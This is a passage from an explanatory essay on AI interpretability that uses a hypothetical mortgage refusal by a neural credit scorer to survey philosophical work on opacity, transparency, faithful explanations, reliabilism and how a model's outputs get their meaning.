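# What it would take for an AI system's behaviour to be intelligible to people

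## What there is to understand when a trained model decides about a person

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand what a computer model does and why. It matters most for machine learning, where engineers let a procedure adjust a program until its outputs fit many examples, rather than writing the program's rules themselves. Lenders, hospitals and public agencies use such models to classify people, and often even the engineers who built a model cannot explain why it decided against a particular person. Computer scientists, philosophers, psychologists and lawyers all work on this problem but disagree on what would count as solving it.

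The philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, describe a small case that brings out most of the difficulty. Lucie applies for a mortgage. Her bank runs the application through SmartCredit, a neural network, which gives her a score of 550, and the bank turns her down. She has three questions:

- What does the 550 mean?
- What makes it mean that?
- Which meaningful considerations led to it?

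The bank can tell Lucie that her score of 550 means she is a high credit risk, but she can reasonably ask how anyone knows that. The score might mean that she will probably miss payments in the next two years, in which case she could respond by showing her savings. It might instead mean that she resembles the people whom the bank's loan officers used to turn away. Her savings would then be irrelevant, and she might want to know what the loan officers had against those people. Or the score might mean nothing and merely be useful to the bank, in which case "high credit risk" is the bank's own claim, which it has to defend with other evidence.

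The word "meaningful" in Lucie's last question is important. A missed payment two years ago is a consideration she can understand, dispute or explain. A value of 0.7 somewhere inside SmartCredit may have been just as much a cause of her score, but she can't use it until someone can tell her what it represents.

### How a network learns to score borrowers

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. The first layer holds the inputs, here the figures from Lucie's application. Each unit in the next layer multiplies each figure by a number called a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes on the total, usually after replacing a negative total with zero. The number a unit passes on is its activation. Each later layer does the same with the activations from the layer before it, until a final unit produces the output.

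A single unit might have two inputs, Lucie's debts as a share of her income (0.6) and her number of missed payments (2). If the weights are 1.5 and 0.4 and the constant is −1.0, the activation is 1.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 2 − 1.0 = 0.7. The network does a great many calculations, none harder than this one.

Nobody chooses the weights by hand. They start out as random numbers, so the first scores are worthless. The engineers then bring in labelled cases: say, the files of past borrowers, each marked 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. For each file they compare the network's output with the label and compute an error score, for instance the square of the difference. If the network gives 0.3 to someone who repaid, the error is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. Now suppose that raising one weight very slightly would bring the output up to 0.31. The error would fall to about 0.476, so the training procedure raises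 that weight. Calculus makes it possible to work out the helpful direction for every weight at once, and the rule for each is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \frac{\partial E}{\partial w}$$

where *E* is the error, the fraction is the rate at which the error changes as the weight changes, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The procedure repeats this over all the files, many times, until the error stops falling much. The engineers then fix the weights, add a step that stretches the output onto the bank's scale, and SmartCredit is ready for Lucie.

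The engineers chose the inputs, the labels and the measure of error, and the training procedure set the model's weights. Nobody wrote a rule about missed payments or decided what the unit with the activation of 0.7 was for.

### Why full access to the numbers is not enough

Suppose the bank gives Lucie the model's weights, the training code and the activation of every unit on the day it scored her. She could then check the arithmetic exactly, but her three questions would still be unanswered.

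Trained networks are hard to understand partly because of their size. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network consists of millions of weights. The code is easy to teach, but they knew of nobody who felt they grasped how such a trained network tells a cat from a dog, although all of it is available to inspect. They argue that people understand a system through a short description of it, and that some systems may have none. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough for unbeatable play. Nobody knows a comparably short method for judging a position in Go. For networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, researchers could not readily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers,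 and the compressed versions were no more readable than the originals.

It is uncertain how far this applies to mortgages. Lillicrap and Kording argue that a network is hard to compress because the world it deals with is complicated, and lending may well be simpler than the visible world. Their conclusion about image networks is also slightly dated, since researchers have now traced parts of the computation in some large models. So Lucie's bank might one day produce a short and accurate summary of SmartCredit's arithmetic.

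Access to a model's weights is of limited help, because the weights alone do not show what the numbers represent. Suppose a clerk removes the column headings from a loan application form and gives the weights to an outsider. The outsider could reproduce every score exactly without learning that the figures concern loans, since the same arithmetic would work on measurements of soil. Restoring the headings would tell the outsider what the inputs represent, but not what the inner units or the final score represent.

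*Making AI Intelligible* contrasts SmartCredit with a program that works with prime numbers. An ordinary program for testing whether 91 is prime divides it by 2, 3, 5 and 7, and returns "not prime" because 7 divides it exactly. Anyone who reads the code can see both what the answer means and why the program gave it, because a programmer wrote each line to do a job that people already understood, whereas SmartCredit has no such lines.

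Engineers who trained a network on repayment records can say that its scores track repayment, and this may be part of what explains the scores' meaning. But a score tracks many things at once. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) illustrates the general difficulty with an argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose dogs regularly cause a certain pattern of activity in someone's brain, and on a dark night a horse causes it too. We want to say that the pattern means *dog* and that the horse produced a mistake. But if meaning were only a matter of what goes along with what, the pattern could equally mean *dog, or horse in bad light*, and there would have been no mistake.

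Lucie's case could be like the horse's. Suppose SmartCredit gives low scores both to people who later default and to people who recently arrived in the country, and Lucie is a reliable payer who arrived last year. Her score of 550 is wrong if it means that she is likely to default, but right if it means that she belongs to one of those two groups. We therefore have to settle what the score means before we can call it an error, and even a complete table of correlations won't settle that.

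### Some terms, applied to Lucie

The **content** of a state or output is what it is about and what it conveys about that thing. If the bank is right, the 550 is about Lucie, and its content is that she is a high credit risk.

The **vehicle** is the physical or computational item that carries the content. For the bank's verdict, it is the numeral on the screen. Inside SmartCredit, it might be the activation of one unit, though researchers increasingly doubt that single units are the right place to look. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, treats patterns spread across many units as often the better candidate. Vehicle and content are easy to confuse. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use the word "feature" sometimes for a component of a model and sometimes for a property of the thing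 the model is processing. Someone who claims to have found "the debt feature" in SmartCredit could therefore mean that they have located a component, or that they have shown that the network is sensitive to debt.

A **representation** is a vehicle together with its content, used by the system in what it does. An analyst might be able to work out Lucie's age from SmartCredit's activations even if the network doesn't use age to reach the score. In that case, the network would not represent her age in this sense. Engineers commonly use the word more loosely, for any internal encoding that helps a model do its task. Landau and Keren object to that usage only when someone draws conclusions from it about what the model's states are really about.

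A **concept** is a way of sorting things that a thinker or system can apply to new cases. An experienced loan officer has a concept of high credit risk, and SmartCredit also sorts new applicants. The two may agree on nearly all applicants while using different concepts. The difference would show up only in unusual cases, such as an applicant with a good salary and no credit history.

A system is **opaque** if a person cannot follow its workings even with full access to its parts. Opacity differs from secrecy. If a bank kept SmartCredit's weights secret, a court could order it to publish them, but publishing them would not make SmartCredit any less opaque.

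Lucie's question about what makes the 550 mean what it does belongs to **metasemantics**, the theory of what gives something its content. Cappelen and Dever are externalists. They hold that content depends on history, surroundings and community as well as on what is inside the system.

### Where the problem came from

People wrote the rules that early expert systems followed, so MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing blood infections, could list the rules behind a diagnosis. Decisions became harder to explain with systems that learn, and in the 2010s this problem became a large research field called explainable AI.

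DARPA, the United States military's research agency, started its Explainable AI programme in 2017. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), a set of slides, lists what a user would want to ask such a system, beginning with "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?", followed by when the system fails and how to correct it. These are sensible questions, and Lucie would like answers to them, but they are meant for a user who already knows what the system did. Lucie would first need to know that it classed her as a high risk, which is what she asked about first.

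European law also increased interest in the subject. The EU's data protection rules, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), have applied since May 2018 and include a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. How much explanation a bank owes is a separate legal question.

Cappelen and Dever came to this subject from the philosophy of language, which has studied for more than a century how words come to be about things. They found no philosophy of language in the main surveys of explainable AI. In their 2021 book, they try applying theories designed for human speech to systems like SmartCredit.

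Since then, discussion has shifted towards what happens inside models. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by finding the components and computations that produce it, and its researchers constantly report that some part of a model "represents" something. Williams and colleagues argue that these reports rely on philosophical assumptions the field should examine, and that philosophers need to learn the technical work. Interpretability researchers have similar concerns. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that better tools have made it easier to mistake seeing a feature for understanding a computation. A researcher may show that information is present in a network without showing that the network uses it, or show that a component matters without showing what it does.

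### When the system answers in sentences

The number 550 on its own clearly needs interpreting. A language model given the same application could write that Lucie is high risk and follow this with a fluent paragraph of reasons, which would make it much easier to miss that this output needs interpreting too.

*AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (Cappelen and Dever, 2024) argues that even when a system prints English sentences, its words may not have the content they have when a loan officer uses them. The system might be using our words for contents of its own, or its outputs might not be the kind of thing that is true or false. Cappelen and Dever present this as a possibility and describe much of the paper as exploratory. A model trained on an enormous amount of human writing is plausibly more likely than a credit scorer to share our meanings, but showing that it does would take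 more than pointing out that its output reads as English.

Lucie can also ask a system that produces sentences why it reached its verdict, which she could never do with SmartCredit. The reply is another output, so her questions about meaning apply to it too, and she also has to ask whether it reports what actually produced the verdict. Williams and colleagues recount how research on this second question developed. Early studies checked only whether models' descriptions of themselves were accurate. The philosopher Robert Long objected that a model might get such descriptions right from general knowledge about systems like itself, with no access to its own states. Researchers then tested whether a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the first one's outputs. Later, researchers at the AI company Anthropic altered a model's internal states to see whether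 it would report the change. Lederman and Mahowald replied that the results showed a model could notice that something had changed, but not that it had direct access to what the altered state was about. Lucie needs the model to have that access, because she wants to know what the considerations were.

Making her refusal intelligible therefore involves a number of separate tasks:

- Does anyone need to understand this decision, and what kind of understanding would serve them?
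- What does the model's score or label mean?
- If the model answers in sentences, what do the sentences mean?
- What do the model's internal states represent?
- Do the model's concepts match ours?
- What can people do when no human concept fits?
- How can someone turn the internal causes of an output into reasons that Lucie can use?
- Do the people who receive an explanation actually understand the model better?
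- Does the explanation meet the bank's legal duty?

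## Deciding whether understanding is needed, and what kind

Several people might ask why Lucie scored 550, and they would want different answers. A bank employee may want to know whether the score is safe to rely on. An engineer who suspects a fault wants to know where in the network to look for it. Lucie wants to know whether the bank has made a mistake about her, and what she could do about it. An answer that satisfied the engineer would probably be useless to Lucie. Calling SmartCredit "interpretable" therefore means very little unless we also say who can understand it, what they can understand about it, and for what purpose.

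### Who wants to understand what

Whether a system is opaque depends on the person trying to understand it. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik takes these to be the steps or states that the person could cite to explain what the system did. An engineer who knows every weight in SmartCredit may still not know these elements. A regulator may need different ones, such as the facts about borrowers that a pattern of activations represents.

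Zednik's example is a system for scoring loan applicants. Following Tomsett and colleagues, he lists the people involved. Tellers enter the data and receive the score, and office staff use it to decide who gets a loan. Applicants are affected by the decision. Past borrowers supplied the records the system learned from. Engineers build and maintain the system, and regulators or auditors examine it.

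To work out what each of them needs, Zednik borrows from David Marr, whose 1982 account of explanation in cognitive science separates several questions about any system that processes information. One can ask what it computes, why that is an appropriate thing to compute, how it does so, and where in the machinery the steps take place. For Lucie's score, the answers might run like this:

- **What:** SmartCredit turns the figures on an application into a number that the bank reads as a measure of risk.
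- **Why:** among past borrowers, people with two missed payments and Lucie's level of debt often failed to repay.
- **How:** the network combines debt and missed payments into an intermediate quantity, and lowers the score as that quantity rises.
- **Where:** a certain group of units carries the intermediate quantity.

A teller needs to know only what SmartCredit computes. The engineers need to know how it computes this and where in the network, because they have to change the network when it goes wrong. Lucie mostly needs to know why, because that answer connects her score with facts about her life that she can check. A table of activations from the bank wouldn't tell her that.

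In his scheme, Zednik takes the meaning of the output for granted. He calls his loan system's output RISK, whereas Lucie's first question was whether her 550 means risk at all.

People's purposes vary as much as their roles. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) surveyed researchers' reasons for wanting interpretable models and found that people generally ask for interpretability when the quantity engineers optimise differs from what people care about once the model is in use. Training rewards SmartCredit for a low error on old files, but not for lending lawfully or for still working after a recession. If a low error on old files were all anybody wanted, the bank could publish the error figure and nobody would need to understand anything further.

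### What would count as understanding a score of 550

Lipton separates knowing how a model works, which he calls transparency, from extracting useful information about it afterwards, which he calls post-hoc interpretation. The bank would be doing post-hoc interpretation if it showed Lucie the past applicants whom SmartCredit treats as most similar to her. She might learn a good deal from that without learning how the network works.

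The strictest form of transparency, which Lipton calls **simulatability**, requires that a person can take Lucie's figures and the weights and work through every calculation that leads to 550 in a reasonable time. At ten seconds per multiplication, a network with a million weights would take someone nearly four months without sleep. (The word is also used more loosely, for how well a person can predict a model's output on a new case by any means.) A less demanding form, decomposability, requires every input, weight and calculation to have an intuitive meaning, so that someone could say what the unit with the activation of 0.7 is for. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For some simple models, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single solution, which would assure Lucie that her score did not depend on the random numbers the network started from. Nobody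 could give such a guarantee for deep networks when Lipton wrote.

A model can have some of these properties and lack others, and Lipton uses this to argue that simple kinds of model are not always easier to understand, contrary to common belief. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, but nobody can hold one with thousands of inputs in mind, and a compact neural network may be more transparent. Even a readable weight can mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity, so a reader who took a positive weight at face value would wrongly conclude that vaccines cause flu.

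*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by Lipton's three properties, and it limits the depth of decision trees to make them simulatable. But it still describes interpretability as ill-defined.

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel (2020) distinguishes three kinds of transparency by what a person knows about the system. Functional transparency means knowing the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries out those rules. Run transparency means knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data involved. Creel rejects tracing a calculation as the test of transparency, because someone might follow the one path through a program that leads straight to an error message and learn nothing about the rest.

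Suppose a clerk entered Lucie's monthly income as her yearly income. SmartCredit would work correctly but score her as if she were much poorer. An expert could study the network's rules and code for years without finding the mistake, because it happened only in that run. Creel gives a more serious example. Courts in the United States have used risk scores that draw on a person's number of past arrests. Where the police are more likely to arrest members of one race for the same crimes, the scores inherit that bias. Detecting it requires knowing how the data were produced, because the bias is not visible in the algorithm or the code.

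Creel argues that a person can have any of these kinds of knowledge without the others. For example, engineers can trace how activations pass through a small neural network and still not know what rule it has learned. Someone who cannot get complete transparency can therefore still ask for the kind that suits their purpose. For a single disputed refusal, it makes sense to start with the run, since checking the data takes little effort and the error may be there.

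*What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) argues that neural networks are already explainable, so nobody needs to make them so. It draws on accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science, one of which holds that to explain an event is to deduce it from a law and particular facts. For example, the law that magnets attract steel, together with the presence of a magnet, explains why a steel ball moved. In the same way, SmartCredit's output of 550 for Lucie can be deduced from its complete list of weights and its rules of arithmetic, which serve as the law, and the figures on her application, which are the facts. A bigger network makes the deduction longer but no less valid, so the deduction is still an explanation however complex the network is.

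Complexity destroys understanding, which depends on the person as well as the explanation. Erasmus and colleagues therefore define interpretation as something we do to an explanation to get a more understandable one. We can make the explanation local, by explaining Lucie's score instead of everybody's. We can approximate the network with a simpler formula. Or we can replace an obscure term with a familiar one, as when someone discovers that a variable *v* in a medical model stands for white tissue on a scan.

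They admit that their view allows explanations that nobody would find satisfying. In ordinary speech an explanation answers somebody's why-question, and a printout of a million weights doesn't answer Lucie's. Whether to call the printout an explanation is largely a dispute about a word. The more important problem is that the deduction ends in the numeral 550 without establishing what the numeral means. Their definition of interpretation is still useful, because it lets us check a simplified account against the full calculation it is supposed to simplify.

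Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that meet four conditions. They must concern the network itself, refer to things that exist in it, give the causes step by step without gaps, and be open to refutation. These conditions require much more than a simpler formula that gives the right outputs.

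Their standard depends on **faithfulness**, which is how accurately an explanation reports what produced the output. Suppose one analyst claims that SmartCredit adds up debts and missed payments, and another claims that it first estimates how long an applicant has lived in the country. If both accounts predict the right score for every applicant on file, Ayonrinde and Jaburi would call both behaviourally faithful. They would call an account explanatorily faithful only if it also matched the network's intermediate activations, layer by layer. The difference matters to Lucie because the second account would suggest that the bank penalises newcomers.

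Even a perfect account of this kind would explain only part of her refusal. If the bank rejects everyone who scores below 600, the network's mechanism explains why she scored 550, but the bank's choice of threshold explains why that score was too low. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that their explanations cover models and not the larger systems that contain them. They also acknowledge that the approach depends on a conjecture, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise well. Lillicrap and Kording give a reason to doubt this conjecture, arguing that some networks may have no short description.

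Researchers also disagree about whether a network has only one correct explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each model has a unique ideal explanation. Williams and colleagues oppose this general view, arguing that scientists rarely find one correct way to divide a complicated system into parts. A biologist may study cells or whole organs, depending on the problem, and neither is the true level. They would judge a division of SmartCredit by how well it helps people predict and change what the network does. The two views are closer than they seem, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and aims, including how much precision the interpreter needs. A network can perform one definite series of calculations and still allow many good summaries of it. An auditor who prefers one summary therefore has to justify it by its purpose,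 and can't just claim that it is how the network really works.

### Understanding the model and understanding borrowers

Suppose researchers meet Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard and find that SmartCredit lowers the score of anyone who moved house in the past year. They now understand something about the model, but they don't yet know whether moving makes people default, whether people tend to move after losing a job, or whether the people in the bank's old files who moved were an unusual group. Cynthia Rudin draws the same distinction in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), where she notes that "explanation" in this field refers to how a model works, not how the world works, and calls the term misleading.

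The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that the main obstacle to learning about the world from a model is often a lack of evidence connecting the model's patterns to the thing people want to understand, rather than the model's opacity. A simple model can have this problem too. Creel mentions Ray Fair's 1978 model of American elections, in which a strong economy gets the governing party re-elected. The model is easy to follow and the correlation is fairly robust, but political scientists still wanted to know what produced the correlation before they would count it as a satisfying theory.

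Sometimes people need both kinds of understanding to notice that anything is wrong. Lipton recounts a case from Caruana and colleagues, in which a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. This matched the records, in which patients with asthma had died less often because hospitals treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had then used the model to decide who needed urgent care, it would have withdrawn the treatment that kept those patients alive. Someone could have learned from the model alone that asthma lowered the predicted risk, but seeing why this was dangerous required knowing how hospitals treated these patients.

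Lucie also needs both kinds of understanding. She has to understand SmartCredit to know whether her savings affected the score, and judging whether they should have depends partly on knowing who repays mortgages.

### Whether a false account can give understanding

Any account short enough for Lucie to read will leave things out, and most will also contain statements that are strictly false. In *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, Demichelis (2024) recalls a Jorge Luis Borges story about an empire whose cartographers make a map as large as the empire itself, which later generations find useless. A useful map has to contain less than the territory. But the usual simplifications of neural networks also get details wrong, like a map that shows a bending road as straight.

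Suppose an analyst studies how SmartCredit's output changes for applications close to Lucie's, and produces this formula, where *d* is debt as a share of income and *m* is the number of missed payments:

$$\text{score} \approx 550 - 300\,(d - 0.6) - 40\,(m - 2)$$

For Lucie, whose debts are 0.6 times her income and who has missed two payments, the formula gives 550. If her debts fell to half her income and she had missed only one payment, it would give 620. Suppose the network itself would give 612. The formula is then close enough for her to learn that she would clear a threshold of 600. For someone with debts of 0.1 times their income and no missed payments, the formula gives 780 but the network gives only 640, because it treats people with hardly any debt as if they had no history of repaying. So the formula is accurate only for cases close to Lucie's, and SmartCredit never calculates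 anything like it. Creel makes the same observation about LIME, a popular method that produces simple local formulas for complicated models. These formulas can accurately describe how the outputs vary around one case, even though the original system reaches those outputs in a completely different way.

Does Lucie understand her score if she learns the formula? Some philosophers hold that understanding is factive, meaning that nobody can understand a thing by believing falsehoods about it. In 2022, Will Fleisher defended simplified accounts of AI systems by comparing them with idealizations in science. Physicists treat planes as frictionless and gas molecules as taking up no space. They know these assumptions are false, but making them helps physicists see what matters most in the cases they study. On this view, the analyst's formula is an idealization, and Lucie can learn from it that debt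 and missed payments made the difference between refusal and acceptance.

A strict defender of factive understanding could accept the example by saying that Lucie understands the true claim that the formula is roughly right for cases like hers. This seems correct, so the philosophical dispute matters little as long as the bank tells her where the formula stops working. If the bank doesn't, she will draw false conclusions from the formula about her brother's application.

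Some falsehoods can mislead even about cases very similar to Lucie's. Suppose the analyst used only applications from people who had recently arrived in the country, because those were the most like hers. Since all of these applicants arrived recently, the formula cannot show what difference arriving recently makes, even if SmartCredit takes 100 points off every one of them. It could predict all their scores and still leave out the fact Lucie would most want to know. Measuring its average error against the network would not reveal the omission, because that error would be small. Whether an idealization is acceptable therefore depends on the question. Lucie could use this formula to decide which debt to pay off, but not to find out whether the bank discriminates against newcomers.

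For the same reason, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's ban on convenient fictions makes sense for research into what networks actually do, but it would be too strict for letters to customers. How well applicants use such simplifications needs to be tested by experiment.

### The case for doing without

Several writers doubt that all this effort is worthwhile. Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine already gets by without the kind of explanation that people demand of machines. Doctors prescribe treatments because trials show that they work, sometimes long before anyone knows how. If a model diagnoses more accurately than the alternatives, a hospital that rejects it for being opaque will harm patients for the sake of a principle it doesn't apply to its drugs. Lipton shares some of this concern, and warns that trying to win doctors' trust with transparent models could conflict with the aim of improving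 health care.

A hospital can decide a lot based on how often an AI system agrees with experts. Erasmus and colleagues describe a network trained on 41,479 mammograms to classify breast tissue by density. In tests, it agreed with expert assessments 77% of the time when sorting tissue into four categories of density, and 87% of the time when sorting it into dense or not dense. In a clinic, the figures were 90% and 94%.

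In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed the idea into a theory they call computational reliabilism. On their view, people are justified in believing the result of an opaque computation if a reliable process produced it, and they can have good evidence of reliability without following the steps. They can test the program against known results, see whether different methods agree, look at its history of successes and failures, and consult experts. Creel reports that cosmologists discovered coding errors unknown to their field when they calculated the same function with two standard software packages and compared the answers. The comparison alone showed that something was wrong, but the scientists had to check details of how each package did its calculations to bring the two into full agreement.

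The philosopher Maya Krishnan drew a more radical conclusion in *Against Interpretability* (2020). According to Erasmus and colleagues, she argues that trying to define interpretability is a mistake because it makes greater transparency look like the only solution to problems with opaque systems, when there are others. A bank worried that SmartCredit discriminates can compare how the model treats similar applicants from different groups, and it can examine the training files. Creel's example of the arrest records partly supports Krishnan, since the fault lay in how people gathered the data. Creel would call finding that fault a kind of transparency and Krishnan need not, but both would have the auditor check the same records.

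In 2019, John Zerilli and colleagues objected to the double standard of demanding more transparency from AI systems than from people. Banks have let loan officers make decisions for centuries, though nobody can inspect a loan officer's neurons. Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft, adds that explanation may never catch up with the growing complexity of models, but that this matters less than it seems to because models can be useful even when people's explanations of them are wrong.

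Understanding might also do damage. Lipton points out that applicants can improve some credit scores by asking for a higher credit limit and spending the same amount, which lowers the share of their limit that they use without making them any more able to repay. The better people understand a score, the more easily they can do this.

### What a good record leaves open

A record shows how a model performed in the conditions that produced the record. The pneumonia model would have had an excellent record, but it would have begun to fail as soon as a hospital acted on its predictions. Credit scores can also become unreliable when borrowers learn to manipulate them. More testing on the old files could not have exposed either problem, because the predictions were right in those files. The breast scanner's agreement with experts also changed, and was higher in the clinic than in the test, but nobody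 could have inferred that from the 77%.

The bank should keep testing SmartCredit as conditions change, as a reliabilist can reply, but testing takes time because a mortgage may take years to go wrong. Someone who knew that SmartCredit relied on a pattern that held only during a period of low interest rates could predict trouble before borrowers defaulted.

Lenders also have a special difficulty with records. When SmartCredit scores someone at 700 and the bank lends, the bank eventually learns whether that person repays, but when it refuses Lucie, it never learns whether she would have repaid. Its records therefore contain almost no information about which refusals were mistakes. The bank could lend to some low scorers as an experiment, though most banks would presumably be reluctant to.

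Suppose, however, that the bank somehow had a complete record, and that SmartCredit was right about 9,500 of 10,000 applicants. It could still be wrong about half of the 100 applicants who had recently arrived in the country. Those 50 cases would be a tenth of all the errors, and nobody would notice them from the overall accuracy of 95%. The bank could check newcomers separately, as Krishnan would probably advise, but someone would first have to think of it. Knowing what the network responds to is one of the best ways to find out which groups to check.

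Separate figures still would not settle Lucie's case. She is a newcomer, and let's suppose she is also self-employed and has large savings. SmartCredit might be right about 50% of newcomers, 90% of the self-employed and 97% of people with her savings. None of these is the probability that it was right about her. Even if she would have defaulted, the bank might have refused her because of where she was born. The refusal would then be recorded as a success, even though it was wrong. A record of outcomes doesn't include the grounds for any decision, so it can't show whether the bank treated one person properly. Whether Lucie has a moral right to hear those grounds is a separate question.

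The complaint about double standards is partly justified. Lipton agrees that people have none of the forms of transparency he describes, and that they may make a decision by one process and explain it by another. He cites evidence that colleges have attributed admissions to virtues such as "leadership", which disguised discrimination. The reason an officer gives Lucie may not be the real one, even if the officer believes it.

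There are still reasons to treat SmartCredit differently from a loan officer. Its mistakes may be less familiar than an officer's. Lipton suggests that if a model goes wrong only where people do, nothing is lost by handing decisions over to it, but if it also fails on cases that people find easy, there may always be some benefit in keeping a person involved. SmartCredit also scores every applicant, so one odd rule in it affects them all, whereas an eccentric officer affects only the applicants he sees. Finally, Lucie can question an officer. She knows roughly what he means by "high risk", and she can show him that a payment he holds against her was never due. Lipton thinks a useful explanation of an automated decision would have to offer the same opportunity, by stating claims that could turn out false and giving people a way to change the decision if they do. But if banks have been accepting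 poor reasons from officers, they should expect better ones from them too.

Rudin disputes the assumption, sometimes made by defenders of interpretability, that they must give up accuracy to get it. Erasmus and colleagues summarise her point as the claim that simpler models may sometimes do the same task equally well. London's argument doesn't apply in those cases, because the hospital can have both the better diagnosis and the understanding. It has to choose between them only when no simpler model does as well.

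### When each side is right

Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, proposes that opacity in medicine is a problem to the extent that it hinders two aims: making sure that a model works beyond the cases it learned from, and helping doctors make good decisions together with machines. This is a sensible approach to lending too, if we add the aim of treating each applicant properly, which matters less in a laboratory.

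Reliability is enough when people soon find out whether the model was right, when conditions stay much the same and using the model doesn't change them, and when only the overall error rate matters. The breast scanner may come close to meeting these conditions if radiologists look at the same images and can overrule it. A bank's use of SmartCredit to estimate how much money to set aside against bad loans may also come close. The bank's managers care about the total, individual errors in opposite directions largely cancel out, and next year's defaults will show how good the estimate was. The managers don't need to understand the model, and can treat the score as evidence without deciding what it means.

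Understanding becomes necessary as those conditions fail. If interest rates double, the managers need to understand both the network and the borrowers to know which of SmartCredit's patterns depended on cheap credit. If an auditor suspects discrimination, testing outcomes is a good start, and Krishnan is right that the auditor should not begin with the weights merely because the problem involves a machine. But a faithful account of what the network uses may be the only way to find a penalty that nobody thought to test for.

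Lucie needs to know whether the bank entered her figures correctly, which facts about her lowered the score, and whether those facts have anything to do with repaying a mortgage. Learning how reliable SmartCredit is would help her least. A simplified account could tell her what she needs if it is faithful about the things she might want to dispute. It would also have to describe what the network computes in words such as "risk", and nobody has yet shown that the score of 550 represents risk.

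## Working out what a model's score or label means

The bank probably has a handbook that lists scores below 600 as "high credit risk". Lucie could accept this as an answer to her first question and still ask her second one, about what makes a 550 mean high credit risk. The handbook entry isn't enough to give the score that meaning, because if somebody at the bank changed the entry to "left-handed", the score still wouldn't tell anyone about her hands.

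Cappelen and Dever look for the meaning of SmartCredit's output mainly in the system's history: who trained it, on which files, and for what purpose. They take theories of human language, remove whatever is specific to humans, and apply the rest to the network.

### Meaning that comes from outside

Cappelen and Dever accept **externalism**, the view that what is inside a thinker or system does not by itself fix its content. **Internalism** is the natural view that it does, so that, for example, what people mean by a word depends entirely on what is in their heads. Externalism became popular in the 1970s because of some examples that internalists found hard to explain.

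Many people know only one thing about the logician Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Saul Kripke imagined that Gödel had stolen the proof from a man called Schmidt. It seems clear that these people would still be talking about Gödel when they used his name, and would be wrong about him. If they used "Gödel" to mean whoever proved the theorem, they would be talking about Schmidt, and would be right that he proved it. Kripke's explanation was that someone gave a baby this name, other people picked it up and meant to use it for the same person, and they passed it on until it reached us. Giving the baby the name is an example of **anchoring**, the event or process that first ties an expression or output to what it stands for.

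Kripke treated words for substances similarly. People tied the word "gold" to some samples, and from then on it stood for whatever substance the samples were made of, long before anyone knew about atomic numbers.

Hilary Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he pointed out that the two words still meant different trees when he used them, because he relied on other people who could tell the trees apart. Tyler Burge imagined a patient who tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. The patient is wrong, because arthritis affects only joints. Burge then imagined the same man, with the same body and private thoughts, in a community where doctors also use "arthritis" for certain pains in the thigh. What he tells his doctor there could be true. Nothing inside the man has changed, so the difference in what he means must come from the people around him.

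If externalism also applies to machines, two networks with the same weights can produce outputs that mean different things. Suppose soil scientists trained a network on measurements from farms and, by coincidence, it ended up with SmartCredit's weights. Given Lucie's figures, it would also produce 550, but its output would not be about mortgages.

### Removing the human parts

These theories don't fit SmartCredit as they stand. In Kripke's chain, each person intends to use the name as the previous person did, but as far as anyone knows, SmartCredit has no intentions. Putnam relied on experts, and Burge's patient would presumably accept his doctor's correction. But a bank employee can't correct SmartCredit by telling it what "high risk" means, so someone has to change its weights instead.

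Cappelen and Dever think the theories describe the human version of something more general, so SmartCredit's outputs could have meaning even if they don't fit those theories. They propose a process of abstraction, in which we ask what each human ingredient contributes to meaning and whether something else could contribute the same thing. For example, the intentions in Kripke's chain connect today's uses of a name to the original naming. SmartCredit's stored weights might similarly connect its outputs to its training, since they preserve the effects of that training until it scores Lucie.

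If abstraction removes everything except a causal connection with the past, nearly every object will have content. A riverbed, for example, is shaped by past floods, but few people would say that its shape means anything. Cappelen and Dever therefore need a way to tell a good abstraction from one that has gone too far, and theirs depends on what people could learn from the system.

### Anchoring a score to borrowers

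On Cappelen and Dever's account, the labelled files that SmartCredit learned from tie a low score to failing to repay, the property that borrowers marked 0 had and the others lacked. Samples tied the word "gold" to gold in the same way. SmartCredit can misjudge people and its scores can still be about failing to repay, just as people who sometimes mistook pyrite for gold could still talk about gold.

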